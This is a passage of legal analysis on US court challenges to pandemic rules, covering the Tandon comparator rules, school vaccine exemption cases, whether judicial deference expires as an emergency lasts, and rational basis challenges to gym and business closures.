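California also limited gatherings in private homes to three households, whatever the purpose. People who wanted to worship at home with more households challenged the limit, and five Supreme Court justices blocked it for them in *Tandon v. Newsom*, decided on April 9, 2021. Kagan, Breyer and Sotomayor dissented, and Roberts would have denied the request but didn't explain why. In an unsigned four-page opinion, the majority set out four rules that it said earlier decisions had already made clear. Kagan objected that the majority was relying on separate opinions and on orders without reasons.

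Suppose four households want to pray together in a living room while a hair salon down the street serves clients from six households at a time.

Under the first rule, strict scrutiny applies whenever a state treats "any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise." California allowed more than three households to gather at the salon but not at the prayer group. It also banned a four-household birthday party, but it still has to justify its limit on the prayer group, even if the salon is the only comparable activity it treats better.

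Under the second rule, judges decide whether two activities are comparable by looking at the government's reason for the restriction, which here was to slow the virus, and comparing the risks the activities pose. They do not consider why people gather. California can therefore defend looser limits on hair salons than on worship only by arguing that salons spread less disease, not by arguing that hairdressers need to earn a living and prayer can wait.

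The third rule puts the burden of proof on the state. California lets the salon operate with precautions, so it must show that the prayer group would be more dangerous even if the group took the same ones, such as wearing masks, sitting apart and opening the windows. The Ninth Circuit had thought such measures might not "translate readily" to a home, but the Supreme Court majority said the state had to explain why not.

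The fourth rule applies when officials change the restriction before the court decides. Suppose the group sues, and a week later California raises the limit to six households. The case does not necessarily become moot, and the group can still get an injunction if it remains under a constant threat that officials will restore the old limit.

The prayer group wins at each step only because it is compared with the salon. Kagan thought the obvious comparison was with a secular gathering in a home. California also barred four households from meeting for a book club or a dinner, so in her view it had already treated religion equally. She wrote that the law does not require a state to treat "apples and watermelons" the same.

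Kagan then argued that California should win even if the salon was the right comparator. The trial court had made three findings from the uncontested testimony of the state's health experts, and the worshippers did not dispute them:

- People at a social gathering tend to stay longer than customers do, and to have longer conversations.
- Houses are usually smaller than commercial premises and have worse ventilation.
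- People are less likely to wear masks and keep their distance in a home, and officials find it harder to enforce the rules there.

The majority wrote that the Ninth Circuit had not concluded that shops and salons were less risky than prayer at home. Kagan quoted the passage in which the Ninth Circuit explained why they were, and her argument is stronger. The majority's best response is that a careful prayer group could deal with most of the risks by meeting briefly, masked, with the windows open. California would then need evidence about masked prayer meetings in ventilated living rooms. Few states could have collected any a year into an epidemic, so putting the burden of proof on the state nearly decides the case by itself.

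The majority also failed to explain how similar two risks must be, or who has to prove the similarity. If the salon really is safer than the religious gathering, the two aren't comparable, and strict scrutiny shouldn't apply.

### Why each reopening weakens the remaining limits

*Tandon* makes the order in which a state reopens activities legally important. To keep a special limit on worship, a state has to show that worship is riskier than every secular activity it treats better. The riskiest secular activity it has reopened therefore sets the standard, and reopening a riskier one raises it.

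The table follows an imaginary state that reopens in stages and keeps churches closed throughout.

| What the state permits indoors | What it must show to keep churches closed |
| --- | --- |
| No gatherings or businesses at all | A reasonable link to public health, under rational basis review |
| Grocery stores | An hour's service is riskier than a short shopping trip, with the same precautions |
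| Hair salons as well | A service is riskier than long, close contact between a stylist and a client |
| Restaurants and movie theaters as well | A service is riskier than an unmasked meal or two hours in a row of seats |

By the last row, the state has almost no arguments left, even though the limit on churches hasn't changed and the virus may be no less dangerous. In February 2021, Gorsuch complained that California "no longer asks its movie studios, malls, and manicurists to wait." He was objecting to how long the ban had lasted, but the businesses he named are also comparators for churches.

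In California too, some of the comparisons that first helped the state later counted against it. In May 2020, Roberts defended its cap on attendance at worship by pointing out that the state restricted films, concerts and spectator sports at least as severely. Eleven months later, in *Tandon*, the majority listed movie theaters and private suites at concerts and sporting events among the places where more than three households could meet.

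Under the equal-treatment test, time matters only because states tend to reopen as it passes. A church could not show unequal treatment in a state that kept everything closed for a year, but it could do so in the second week if the state had already reopened its casinos. Even then, the comparison would help the church only if a majority of justices accepted it. In May 2020, Kavanaugh compared churches to restaurants, offices and hair salons, but he was in dissent. In July 2020, the Court refused to lift a 50-person cap on a Nevada church, although the state's casinos were open under looser limits.

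Governments usually have sensible reasons to reopen workplaces before large gatherings. People need wages, and an employer can enforce a safety plan more easily than a pastor can. Under *Tandon*, the need for wages doesn't count. The employer's safety plan does, because it affects risk, but the state must show why a congregation could not follow a similar one. Officials who want a limit on worship to last are better off writing one rule about crowding, masks and length of stay for all indoor spaces. If they then grant exemptions that businesses ask for, they put the whole rule at legal risk. Barrett's remark about the chorister implies that a single exemption for film studios could have ended California's singing ban in churches.

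### Changing an order during the lawsuit

When the Court blocked New York's caps, they no longer applied to the diocese or to Agudath Israel. After the two had filed their applications, Cuomo reclassified their neighborhoods from orange to yellow, which let them fill half their seats, at least as much as they had asked for.

Roberts thought the Court should therefore wait. The governor might reinstate the caps, he wrote, "But he also might not." If the caps returned, the churches and synagogues could apply again and the Court could act quickly. Roberts considered overriding health officials during a deadly pandemic a serious step, and he saw no need to take it while the caps did not affect the applicants. Breyer, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, added that the Court might decide a renewed application in a day or two, or perhaps in hours. The appeals court had scheduled a full hearing for December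 18, and Breyer wanted to let it rule first.

The majority replied that the case was not moot and that the threat remained. Its opinion lists eight changes to the zones between October 21 and November 23. Gorsuch noted that the plaintiffs had needed weeks to reach the Supreme Court, and that Cuomo had loosened the limits just as the justices were preparing to act. If they dismissed the case, he could tighten the limits the next day and loosen them again before the next challenge arrived. Officials were also saying that all of New York City would soon be an orange zone.

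Kavanaugh had a simpler argument for acting at once. The injunction would not harm New York if no church ended up in a red or orange zone again, and it would protect any that did from caps that were probably unlawful. This is persuasive to anyone who already thinks the caps were unlawful. Sotomayor thought they had worked, and she found it ironic that the diocese had escaped them because infections in its area had come down. In her view, the injunction was harmful because it stopped Cuomo from using the same caps if infections rose again.

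In *Tandon*, the majority applied the same reasoning to an order that was about to expire. California had changed its policy shortly after the worshippers applied to the Court, but the three-household limit was to stay in force until April 15. The justices blocked it on April 9, both because it had six days left and because officials with a record of "moving the goalposts" could reinstate it at any time.

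A state can still make a case moot by giving up a restriction for good, but it cannot count on a temporary change to do so while it keeps the power to change back. Without this rule, a governor could avoid any ruling by relaxing an order each time a case reached the Supreme Court. But an official who relaxes a limit in good faith, because infections have fallen, may also lose the power to restore it.

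### Vaccines after the pandemic

*Tandon* was an order about interim relief, but judges have treated its rules as general law on religious exercise. The largest test of those rules has been school vaccination. Some states exempt children who cannot safely take a vaccine but not children whose parents object on religious grounds. A parent can argue that the medical exemption treats secular conduct better than religious conduct. Under *Tandon*, judges compare the risks of the conduct rather than the reasons for it, and an unvaccinated child can spread measles whatever the reason for the exemption.

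New York allowed medical and religious exemptions from its school vaccination rules until 2019, when it repealed the religious one after the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. It later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. The schools and some Amish parents sued. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, explained why the medical exemption is not comparable to a religious one.

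They defined New York's aim as protecting the health of everyone in the state, especially children. Exempting a child whom a vaccine would hurt serves that aim, and a religious exemption does not. They also compared the exemptions' total effects. Religious exemptions had outnumbered medical ones five to one, and in six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was centered, up to 20 percent of students had them. A medical exemption covers a specific vaccine and must be renewed every year, while the religious one had covered every vaccine for as long as the child attended a school.

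The Amish families answered that they were a tiny, isolated group who posed less risk than all the state's medically exempt children combined. The judges rejected this argument because outbreaks start where unvaccinated children are concentrated, and nearly every child in these schools was unvaccinated.

The argument from numbers fits *Tandon* well because it is about risk. The argument from the state's aim is weaker. If New York can define its aim broadly enough for a medical exemption to serve it, California could have defined its aim as protecting both health and livelihoods, and letting hair salons open would have served that aim too. *Tandon* was supposed to rule out that kind of justification.

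Parents had a second argument, from *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a school board had to let parents withdraw young children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion. The Court relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which had excused Amish teenagers from school after the eighth grade. Under *Mahmoud*, a law that interferes with a child's religious upbringing in the way the law in *Yoder* did gets strict scrutiny even if it is neutral and general, so a parent challenging such a law does not need a comparator.

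For some months it seemed that this might defeat vaccine mandates. In October 2025, the justices refused a California parent's emergency request with no noted dissent, according to NTD's *Supreme Court Won’t Exempt California Schoolchild From Vaccination Mandate* (2025). But on December 8 they set aside an earlier Second Circuit ruling against the Amish families and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, without giving further reasons, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald* page. The Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, according to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, a 2026 essay.

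Two appeals courts have since declined to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccine mandates, though the December order may have been a hint that they should. The first case came from West Virginia, where a couple wanted a religious exemption for a daughter who attended an online public school. In *Krystle Perry v. Stacy Marteney*, Wilkinson (2026) wrote for a two-to-one majority of the Fourth Circuit that the state did not have to grant one. The parents had offered three comparators: children taught at home or in small private groups, adults who work in schools, and children with medical exemptions. The majority conceded that the mandate could be broader, but held that a law does not stop being general merely because it makes classifications (passage reprinted in Religion Clause, 2026). Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented and read the December order as a binding instruction to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccine mandates.

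The Second Circuit reached the same result on June 30, 2026. It reasoned that *Mahmoud* concerns what schools teach children and whether officials displace parents in forming a child's faith. A vaccination rule involves neither, even if it burdens a family more than a storybook would.

In September, the West Virginia parents asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, according to their lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom. *Hilgers Urges Supreme Court to Hear Online Student's Vaccination Challenge* (Vail, 2026) reports that Nebraska's attorney general led a 16-state effort in support. The Ninth Circuit heard a similar California case in April. On December 3, 2026, the justices refused an emergency request from a father in Maine who wanted a religious exemption for his son. He had argued, much as the Amish families did, that Maine excuses other children on medical grounds. NPR's *Supreme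 Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) notes that Alito and Gorsuch would have ruled for him. The refusal does not settle the legal question, but the mandates remain in force for now.

The Colorado preschool case may settle more of this. The first question before the Supreme Court is whether a challenger must show either that the rules exempt "identical secular conduct" or that officials have unlimited discretion over exemptions. In the questions the Court published, the Catholic preschools say that lower courts have split seven to four over which exemptions count. They object that Colorado lets other preschools favor some groups, such as children with disabilities and children from low-income families. Colorado answers that those preferences are consistent with its anti-discrimination rules.

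The justices heard the case on November 3, 2026. A Justice Department lawyer supporting the preschools told them that "the court currently has a mess" (Whitehurst and Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program*). After the argument, CBS News reported that a majority appeared ready to rule against Colorado (*Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*). If the justices accept looser comparisons, parents will have a better argument that a medical exemption counts as comparable.

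## The argument that judicial tolerance expires with time

Under *Tandon*, a state's legal position weakens over time only because states tend to reopen businesses. Several justices also argued more directly that courts owe officials less deference once an emergency is no longer new. That argument doesn't depend on religion, so it could apply to other emergency powers. Alito stated it most fully in July 2020, when a Nevada church asked the justices to lift a limit on attendance.

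### Ninety worshippers in Nevada

Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley, a church in rural Nevada, wanted to hold services for about 90 people, half of its fire-code capacity. It planned to cut its services to 45 minutes, seat families six feet apart and send people in and out along one-way paths. But Governor Steve Sisolak's reopening plan limited houses of worship to 50 people, regardless of the building's size. Casinos, gyms, breweries and bowling alleys could fill to half capacity, which meant thousands of people in a big Las Vegas casino.

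On July 24, 2020, in *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Nevada's cap on attendance at worship services in place. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Alito wrote in the main dissent that Nevada was plainly favoring casinos over worship, but he accepted that the first restrictions of the pandemic had been understandable.

He argues that officials have to act at once when an emergency begins, and may lack the time, information and expertise to write precise rules. Courts may therefore tolerate "very blunt rules" at that stage. As the months pass, scientists gather evidence and officials get time to use it. In his view, judges should then expect rules that take more care over constitutional rights, and a governor who keeps a blunt rule needs a better defense of it than at first.

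Alito applied this to Nevada, where Sisolak had declared a state of emergency on March 12 and issued the directive on May 28. More than four months had passed since the declaration, and Alito concluded that the problem was now "considered yet discriminatory treatment" of worship rather than urgency.

On Alito's view, officials can eventually no longer use haste as an excuse, even if infections are still rising. He noted that Nevada's cases had spiked sharply since the casinos reopened. He cited the spike as evidence that officials were not enforcing the casino rules strictly, though it is also a reason to limit crowds.

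Nevada is an odd example because its directive was fairly detailed. It had separate sections for bowling alleys, breweries, gyms and casinos, and state guidance let groups of up to 50 sit together in the grandstand at a bowling tournament. A government with no information and no time is more likely to write one rule for everybody. Officials need information to decide which exemptions are safe, so ignorance is a better excuse for closing everything than for closing everything except casinos. Haste would have been a poor defense even if Governor Sisolak had exempted casinos in the first week.

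Kavanaugh joined Alito's dissent and also wrote his own. He too mentioned that Nevada had more than four months to adjust its rules. But the test he used, which he applied again to New York in November, does not depend on time, so a church could win under it on the first day of an emergency. When a secular business complains that another business is treated better, Kavanaugh thought courts should be "extremely deferential", and he gave no date on which that deference would end.

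### Three clocks

Alito's argument conflates three things that change at different speeds after an emergency begins: what officials know, how long they have had to write their rules, and what alternatives they have.

Knowledge accumulates unevenly, and better evidence sometimes favors the state rather than the challenger. By November 2020, Sotomayor could quote an American Medical Association brief stating that experts generally considered religious services among the riskiest activities. A state with that evidence has a better case for limiting worship than a state that is guessing. In February 2021, the justices blocked California's ban on all indoor services but let the state keep its ban on singing in church, for which it had specific evidence.

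Alito measured the time officials had to draft their rules, which increases as an emergency continues. But it isn't obvious whether to count up to the order or up to the ruling. Sisolak's directive came 11 weeks into the emergency, and the Court ruled on it about 19 weeks in. A health department in the middle of a surge may also have less time for drafting than it had in a quiet summer. And officials can use their time well on one part of a rule and badly on another. Governor Cuomo introduced New York's colored zones seven months after he declared an emergency, and they were more precise than a statewide limit, but his red-zone cap of ten worshippers was the same for every large church, whatever its size.

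The alternatives to emergency restrictions depend on tests, treatments and vaccines, so they can change little for months and then expand quickly. Americans outside clinical trials could not get a COVID-19 vaccine until December 14, 2020. By late October 2021, three vaccines were available and more than 200 million Americans had received at least one dose.

A judge who relies on the passage of time should consider it in light of the state's defense. If a governor says he had no time to write a more precise rule, the judge should ask how long he had to draft one. If he says nothing milder would work, the judge should ask what tests and vaccines were available when he made the order. The passage of four months is a good answer to the first defense, but it does little to show whether a milder measure existed.

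How much the passage of time matters depends on the legal test. Under rational basis review, a state may use a crude rule indefinitely, so it hardly matters how long officials have had to write a better one. Strict scrutiny already requires a state to show that milder measures would not work, and that gets harder as milder measures become available. Much of the argument therefore needs no special rule for emergencies. Alito added the leniency at the start to ordinary strict scrutiny.

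The danger itself can rise or fall no matter how long these three clocks have run, and the Court's older cases about temporary emergencies were mainly about that danger.

### Rents in Washington, mortgages in Minnesota

The First World War brought so many people to Washington, D.C., so quickly that landlords could charge very high rents. In October 1919, Congress passed a law that let the city's tenants stay after their leases ran out if they kept paying rent, which a commission could adjust. Congress declared that the war had caused an emergency and limited the law to two years.

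In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Supreme Court counted a law's short duration in the government's favor. The law let tenants stay after their leases expired. Hirsh had bought a building and wanted his tenant's space back when the lease expired at the end of 1919, but the tenant, Block, refused to leave. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the law, writing that a time limit, "to tide over a passing trouble", might justify a law that the Court could not uphold as a permanent change.

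Congress then extended the law twice. The second time, in May 1922, it declared that the emergency still existed, and it kept the law in force until May 1924. In August 1922 the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency of 1919 had ended.

Holmes again wrote for the Supreme Court majority in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). He reasoned that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating once the emergency ends or the facts change, even if it was valid when passed. In his view, judges should respect a legislature's declaration about present conditions but need not accept an obvious mistake. He called Congress's 1922 declaration "no more than prophecy" so far as it concerned the future.

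Holmes then noted that the government needed fewer employees than it had during the war, and that the owners had filed an affidavit about extensive new building. High living costs alone, he thought, would not justify the law. He wrote that, on what the justices already knew, they would have to say that the law no longer operated in 1924. But the dispute was about rents in 1922, so he sent the case back for a trial court to establish what conditions had been at different dates. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote separately that the rent order was void against these owners regardless of the emergency, so the Court had no need to discuss it.

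The third case came from the Depression. A Minneapolis couple fell behind on their mortgage, and in May 1932 the lender bought their house at a foreclosure sale for $3,700.98. State law gave them a year to buy it back. Shortly before the year ended, Minnesota passed a law that let judges extend the period, but not beyond May 1, 1935. A judge gave the couple the full extension on condition that they pay $40 a month.

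The lender relied on the Constitution's clause forbidding states to impair the obligation of contracts. In *Home Building and Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the Minnesota law. "Emergency does not create power," Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, but it may give a state the occasion to use a power it already has. He stressed that the relief was temporary and conditional, and that a judge could shorten an extension if circumstances changed. He also wrote that courts may always inquire whether an emergency still exists, and that the law could not validly outlast the emergency that had produced it.

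These cases give judges clear grounds to ask whether an emergency is over. In 2020 the judge in *Baptiste v. Kennealy*, a challenge to a pandemic ban on evictions, quoted the rule about changed facts from the Supreme Court's *Chastleton* decision. But the older cases only partly support Alito's argument. The rent law in *Chastleton* lost its justification because the housing shortage had eased, whereas nobody could say in July 2020 that the epidemic had ended. Holmes also did not ask whether Congress had had time to write a better rent law. *Blaisdell* is closer to Alito's argument, because Hughes also examined whether the relief suited the emergency. All three cases concerned property or contracts, where judges now usually apply a lenient test, and all three involved laws written by a legislature.

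In *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (2023), the law professor Amanda Tyler finds that American courts have mostly deferred to the government during wars and other emergencies, and that rulings against it have often come as the emergency was ending or after it was over. A military commission tried the people accused of conspiring to kill Abraham Lincoln, and the government hanged four of them in July 1865. A year later, with the Civil War effectively over, the Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* that military courts could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Such a ruling is evidence that judges become bolder once the danger has passed, which is also what one would expect from *Chastleton*. By contrast, the Court issued its worship ruling of November 2020 while infections were climbing.

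### "Expired according to its own terms"

When the Supreme Court blocked New York's caps that November, Gorsuch wrote that Roberts had been willing to defer in May because the emergency was new and officials knew little about the disease. COVID-19 had been a serious problem for about three months then, but the country was now about to enter a second calendar year with it, so Roberts's rationale had "expired according to its own terms." Gorsuch added that even if the Constitution had been suspended for a time, the suspension could not be prolonged.

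Some of the reasoning in Roberts's concurrence was tied to circumstances at the time. When the U.S. Supreme Court issued its order in May, he wrote that "at this time" there was "no known cure, no effective treatment, and no vaccine." He also relied on the fact that officials were still adjusting their response as conditions changed. A reader could fairly infer that the answer might differ later.

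But most of those conditions had not changed by November 25. Gorsuch later wrote that no vaccine had been available to the public on that date, and that the country then had comparably few treatments. New York was still changing its zones every few days. Roberts's other reasons, that judges lack expertise in epidemics and can't be removed by voters, do not weaken with time. The only clear change was that officials had had time to draft their orders, since Cuomo had been governing under an emergency declaration for more than eight months, and Gorsuch would have had a stronger argument if he had relied on that alone.

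Gorsuch wrote only for himself, and the unsigned majority opinion did not mention how long the emergency had lasted. It relied on differences between New York's rules for worship and its rules for business. Kavanaugh, who was also in the majority, still thought courts owed states substantial deference. He explained the different outcomes in the three states' cases mainly by the severity of their caps on attendance at worship, which were 10 or 25 people in New York, 50 in Nevada and up to 100 in California. He also warned that the epidemic might get worse until vaccines were readily available.

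### Breyer's numbers

Breyer responded that New York's average of new confirmed cases had risen from around 700 a day at the end of the summer to over 4,800. The national daily count was higher than it had ever been, and more than 250,000 Americans had died. He wrote that officials still had to act immediately, that their information was probably limited, and that they would find it difficult to make exceptions. Alito had associated these conditions with the first days of an emergency, but in Breyer's view a second surge could produce them again.

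The figures refute the claim that an emergency fades with time, but they are weaker evidence against Alito's version of the argument, which allows for a growing danger. A sevenfold rise in infections is a strong reason to impose a strict limit, but it does not explain why the limit should be ten people in a church with 1,000 seats, or why an acupuncturist should have no limit. Cuomo had also designed the zones in advance so that the rules would tighten as infections rose. He had therefore chosen the limit of ten before most of the neighborhoods that might face it were in a red zone, so haste does not convincingly explain his choice.

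Breyer is more persuasive on whether the Court should have intervened before the case was over. If the caps turned out to be lawful, blocking them in November, with 4,800 cases a day, would do far more harm than it would have in August, with 700. The passage of time had therefore helped New York on this question.

### The second Lent

When the justices blocked California's ban on indoor worship services in February 2021, Gorsuch expected the state to argue that its restrictions were only temporary because vaccination had begun. He answered that the "temporary" ban had been in place since August and that California had applied it routinely since March. He said officials kept adopting new benchmarks that made the return of liberty seem close. With a second Lent, Passover and Ramadan approaching, he thought it was too late for the state to defend extreme measures as a temporary necessity, "if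 it ever could."

This is mostly an argument about the burden on worshippers and has little to do with what officials knew. A congregation loses more by missing two Easters than by missing one, even if the science is the same in both years. The argument also has better support in the older law than Alito's does. Holmes held in *Block* that a short duration can justify a measure that would be invalid if permanent, so repeated extensions ought to weaken that justification. Judge Duncan had upheld the limits on abortion in Texas partly because they were "a delay, not a ban", which is harder to say of a restriction in its eleventh month.

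Both sides could use vaccines to support their case. California argued that the end was near, so a few more weeks of restrictions would save many lives and do limited harm. That is a serious argument, since a person who avoids infection until vaccination may never get seriously ill. Gorsuch doubted the timetable, understandably after nearly a year of revised benchmarks. Missed deadlines are a reason to doubt officials' forecasts, but they don't show that waiting for a vaccine is pointless once doctors are giving it to people.

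The argument, which had previously appeared in a dissent and in one justice's concurrence, gained more support in the U.S. Supreme Court's February ruling. Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's statement, and Barrett and Kavanaugh wrote that they agreed with it except on the singing ban. Five justices had therefore accepted its passage about temporary measures.

Gorsuch's passage on the length of the restrictions was not a holding. The Court's order gave no reasons, and before he discussed length, Gorsuch had already concluded that the ban failed strict scrutiny because shops and salons were open. His words "if it ever could" suggest that he might have voted the same way in the first month. Roberts also voted to lift the ban, but he objected to the state's failure to consider worshippers' interests and did not mention how much time had passed. A trial judge could reasonably treat the passage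 as a warning to governors, but it set no time limit for her to apply.

### An interest that cannot stay compelling forever

Gorsuch went further in October 2021, in a case about Maine's requirement that certain healthcare workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 to keep their jobs. The rule excused people with a doctor's note but had no religious exemption. A physician and eight other workers objected because they believed the vaccines were linked to cell lines from aborted fetuses, and they asked the justices to block the rule.

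A Supreme Court majority denied emergency relief in *John Does 1–3 v. Mills* (2021). Barrett, joined by Kavanaugh, relied on the standard for granting such relief, not on how long the emergency had lasted. She wrote that an applicant must show that the Court would probably take the case, and that applicants should not be able to force the justices to preview their views on a new question without full briefing and argument.

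Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He accepted for this case that slowing COVID-19 was a compelling interest, as the Court had said 11 months earlier, but wrote that it "cannot qualify as such forever." He reasoned that there were now more ways to limit the disease's harm. The country had no widely distributed vaccine in November 2020 and now had three. A drug company had just reported that its experimental pill halved the risk of hospitalization and death. About 70 percent of Maine's population was fully vaccinated. He added that civil liberties are in serious danger when governments declare indefinite emergencies.

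Alito had argued in July 2020 that a state must pursue its aim more carefully as time passes. Gorsuch was now arguing that the aim itself may become less compelling. His argument is closer to *Chastleton*, and it is hard to reject as a general claim. At some point a disease becomes an ordinary health problem, and a government should no longer be able to rely on the risk it posed in its first year. But Gorsuch did not say when that would happen or how a judge would recognize it. His dissent did not depend on this point, because he assumed that Maine's interest was still compelling.

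The argument also fits a vaccination rule awkwardly. The interest in fighting COVID-19 had weakened largely because so many people were vaccinated, and Maine was trying to get more people vaccinated. A state that replaces church closures with a vaccination rule for hospital staff is doing roughly what Alito had asked for, using new tools to write a narrower rule. The nine workers could still complain that they lost their jobs under the narrower rule and that Maine treated medical objections better than religious ones, but those complaints would have been just as strong on the first day vaccines were available.

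Gorsuch's argument from elapsed time is stronger when he applies it to Maine's evidence. The state said that 90 percent of staff at covered facilities had to be vaccinated, but its own website showed that hospitals had already passed 91 percent and surgical centers 92 percent, while other facilities were at roughly 85 percent or more. An official who sets a numerical target should check whether it has been reached, and after 18 months of the pandemic Maine had the data to do so. But the figures don't prove that the rule was unnecessary. One of the news reports Gorsuch cited described a jump in vaccinations as the deadline approached, so the rule had probably produced some of the increase.

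### Whether a new variant restarts the clock

A surge of the same virus increases the danger but gives officials little new to learn. A new variant is a harder case, for example one that spreads faster, may evade the vaccines, and arrives after a state has lifted its limits on gatherings.

A new variant partly restores lack of knowledge as a reason for courts to defer. Officials don't yet know how ill the variant makes people or how well the vaccines protect them, but they still know a great deal about how the virus spreads in a crowded room. Lack of alternatives becomes a reason to defer again only if the vaccines and treatments really do fail. The state can barely claim that it again lacks time to draft a careful rule, because it has its old orders on file along with the rulings that struck some of them down, and it could have prepared a better rule while infections were low.

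If Alito's argument is right, courts should give the state some new tolerance, but only for rules that respond to the new uncertainty. The state could restrict gatherings of vaccinated people for a few weeks while laboratories test whether the vaccines work. It could not return to a ten-person cap for large churches, because a cap based on the building's size was already available.

Somebody also has to decide whether a variant is new enough to matter, and a governor would have an incentive to describe every wave as a new emergency. Congress faced a similar temptation in 1924. On April 28, a week after *Chastleton*, the House heard a resolution that would let members propose a new text for a pending rent bill. That text began by declaring that the emergency in Washington "still exists and continues" (Congressional Record, 1924). Holmes had just written in *Chastleton* that such a declaration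 deserves respect and that judges may check it against the facts. Under that rule, a governor could not regain the courts' deference merely by announcing a new emergency, but early hospital data showing that vaccinated people were falling seriously ill would give judges a reason to accept that one had begun.

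## Business closures, masks and vaccines under the lenient test

Gym owners, furniture dealers and students also sued over pandemic rules, most of them without a specially protected right to rely on. Their cases are a better guide than the worship cases to how courts would treat an order to stop training or releasing AI models, because such an order would mainly stop commercial work. Judges usually applied rational basis review, under which Alito's argument about the passage of time helps a challenger much less.

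### How a governor defends a gym closure

By June 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan was reopening her state one sector at a time. Bars, restaurants and hair salons could open with restrictions, but indoor gyms had to stay closed except in the far north. Gym owners sued, arguing mainly that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

The closure did not burden a fundamental right or classify people by something like race, so both sides agreed that rational basis review applied.

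In 2020, Judge Paul Maloney of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled for gym owners, finding that the state had treated gyms differently "without any justification for the distinction, given the record", according to *Federal Judge*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He had offered to take evidence, but nobody presented any, and Governor Whitmer's lawyers said little more than that gyms were dangerous. Maloney accepted that the bar was extremely low, but thought the state had to offer at least one supporting fact.

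The Sixth Circuit suspended Judge Maloney's ruling on June 24, in *League of Independent Fitness Facilities and Trainers, Inc. v. Whitmer* (2020). The judges explained that under rational basis review, a court presumes that the order is constitutional, and the challenger must disprove every reason that could conceivably support it, including reasons the governor never had in mind. They relied on *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a Supreme Court case about cable television, which allows a government to use "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Whitmer therefore did not have to provide what Maloney had asked for. Her written brief had still given a reason: people in gyms breathe hard and sweat in an enclosed room, and share equipment all day.

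The owners could still point out that the virus spreads in bars. The judges conceded that the order left open some places where the virus might spread easily, but they did not think this mattered, because under *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) a state may deal with one part of a problem and neglect the rest.

This is why awkward lists of "essential" businesses usually survive in court. A state can keep liquor stores open and close bookshops if anyone can think of a sensible reason for the difference, including an economic one. Under the rule the Supreme Court later announced in *Tandon*, a closed church could have used the open restaurants as comparators, but the gym owners could not, so each reopening did little for their legal position.

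The passage of time did not help the gym owners either. The judges noted that many other states had let people resume most ordinary activities, and they found it "somewhat understandable" that Michigan's slower pace had led to lawsuits. They also quoted an earlier Sixth Circuit remark, from a worship case decided under a stricter test, that the law may take "periodic naps during a pandemic" but must not sleep through one. They said they sympathized deeply with the owners, who might lose their businesses, but left the closure in place while the appeal continued.

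The Sixth Circuit was probably right about the law, though Maloney's frustration is understandable. If officials may rely on speculation, they have little legal incentive to check whether they are right, and an owner who collects good evidence may gain nothing by it.

### The furniture store and Walmart

On March 19, 2020, Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania closed every business that his staff had not classified as "life-sustaining". The order had no end date. R.W. McDonald & Sons, a small furniture and appliance store, had to close, while Walmart, Lowe's and Home Depot could keep selling the same goods. The store estimated that it lost about $300,000 in revenue.

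It joined other businesses and several politicians in a suit, *County of Butler v. Wolf* (2020), before Judge William Stickman. He heard eighteen witnesses in July and ruled on September 14 that the closures were unconstitutional, as were the state's stay-at-home orders and its limits on gatherings of 25 people indoors and 250 outdoors.

Wolf's lawyers had asked for the very lenient test that some courts took from *Jacobson*. Stickman refused to apply it, largely because the restrictions had no clear end. Courts may defer in a brief crisis, he wrote, but "that deference cannot go on forever." He relied on Alito's dissent in the Nevada church case and on Wiley and Vladeck's essay. Wolf had suspended the harshest measures but not rescinded them, so he could bring them back at any time. One of his deputy chiefs of staff could not say whether the state would ever lift every restriction. On August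 31 Wolf had renewed his emergency declaration for another 90 days, and the legislature could not end it without his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The time that had passed therefore affected his choice of test. This mattered a great deal for the gathering limits, because the ordinary test for them was intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonably close fit between a rule and its purpose. But the ordinary test for closing a shop is rational basis review, which Stickman said he was applying, so rejecting the suspension doctrine only replaced an extremely lenient test with another lenient one.

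Stickman struck the closures down anyway, mostly because of how officials had made the list. The policy team, whose members had no medical background, never wrote down a definition of "life-sustaining" and changed the list ten times in ten weeks. More than 42,000 businesses asked for waivers. The state stopped accepting requests on April 3 because it could not keep up, but it went on changing the list until late May. Stickman also thought the closures did not reduce contact between people as intended, because a customer who could not buy a lamp at a closed store went to Walmart, where the crowds were bigger.

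Most of these faults already existed in the spring. The state had no written definition on March 19, and Walmart was open then too. But Stickman had better evidence in September. In May, another federal judge in Pennsylvania had refused to block Wolf's orders in *Benner v. Wolf* because the challengers had nothing to contradict the governor's policy decisions. Stickman distinguished that case partly because his own record was fuller.

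In *Butler*, Stickman applied a stricter test than rational basis review as the Sixth Circuit described it. The evidence was also better, but most of it would have been irrelevant in the Sixth Circuit, where the challenger must defeat every conceivable reason for an order and it doesn't matter how officials arrived at it. One conceivable reason for closing McDonald's, the furniture store, is that someone who buys a lamp while shopping for food at Walmart makes one trip instead of two, and the furniture store's employees stay at home. Stickman didn't consider this possibility. He required "objective definitions and measurable criteria", which is a sensible thing to expect of a government that is closing people's businesses.

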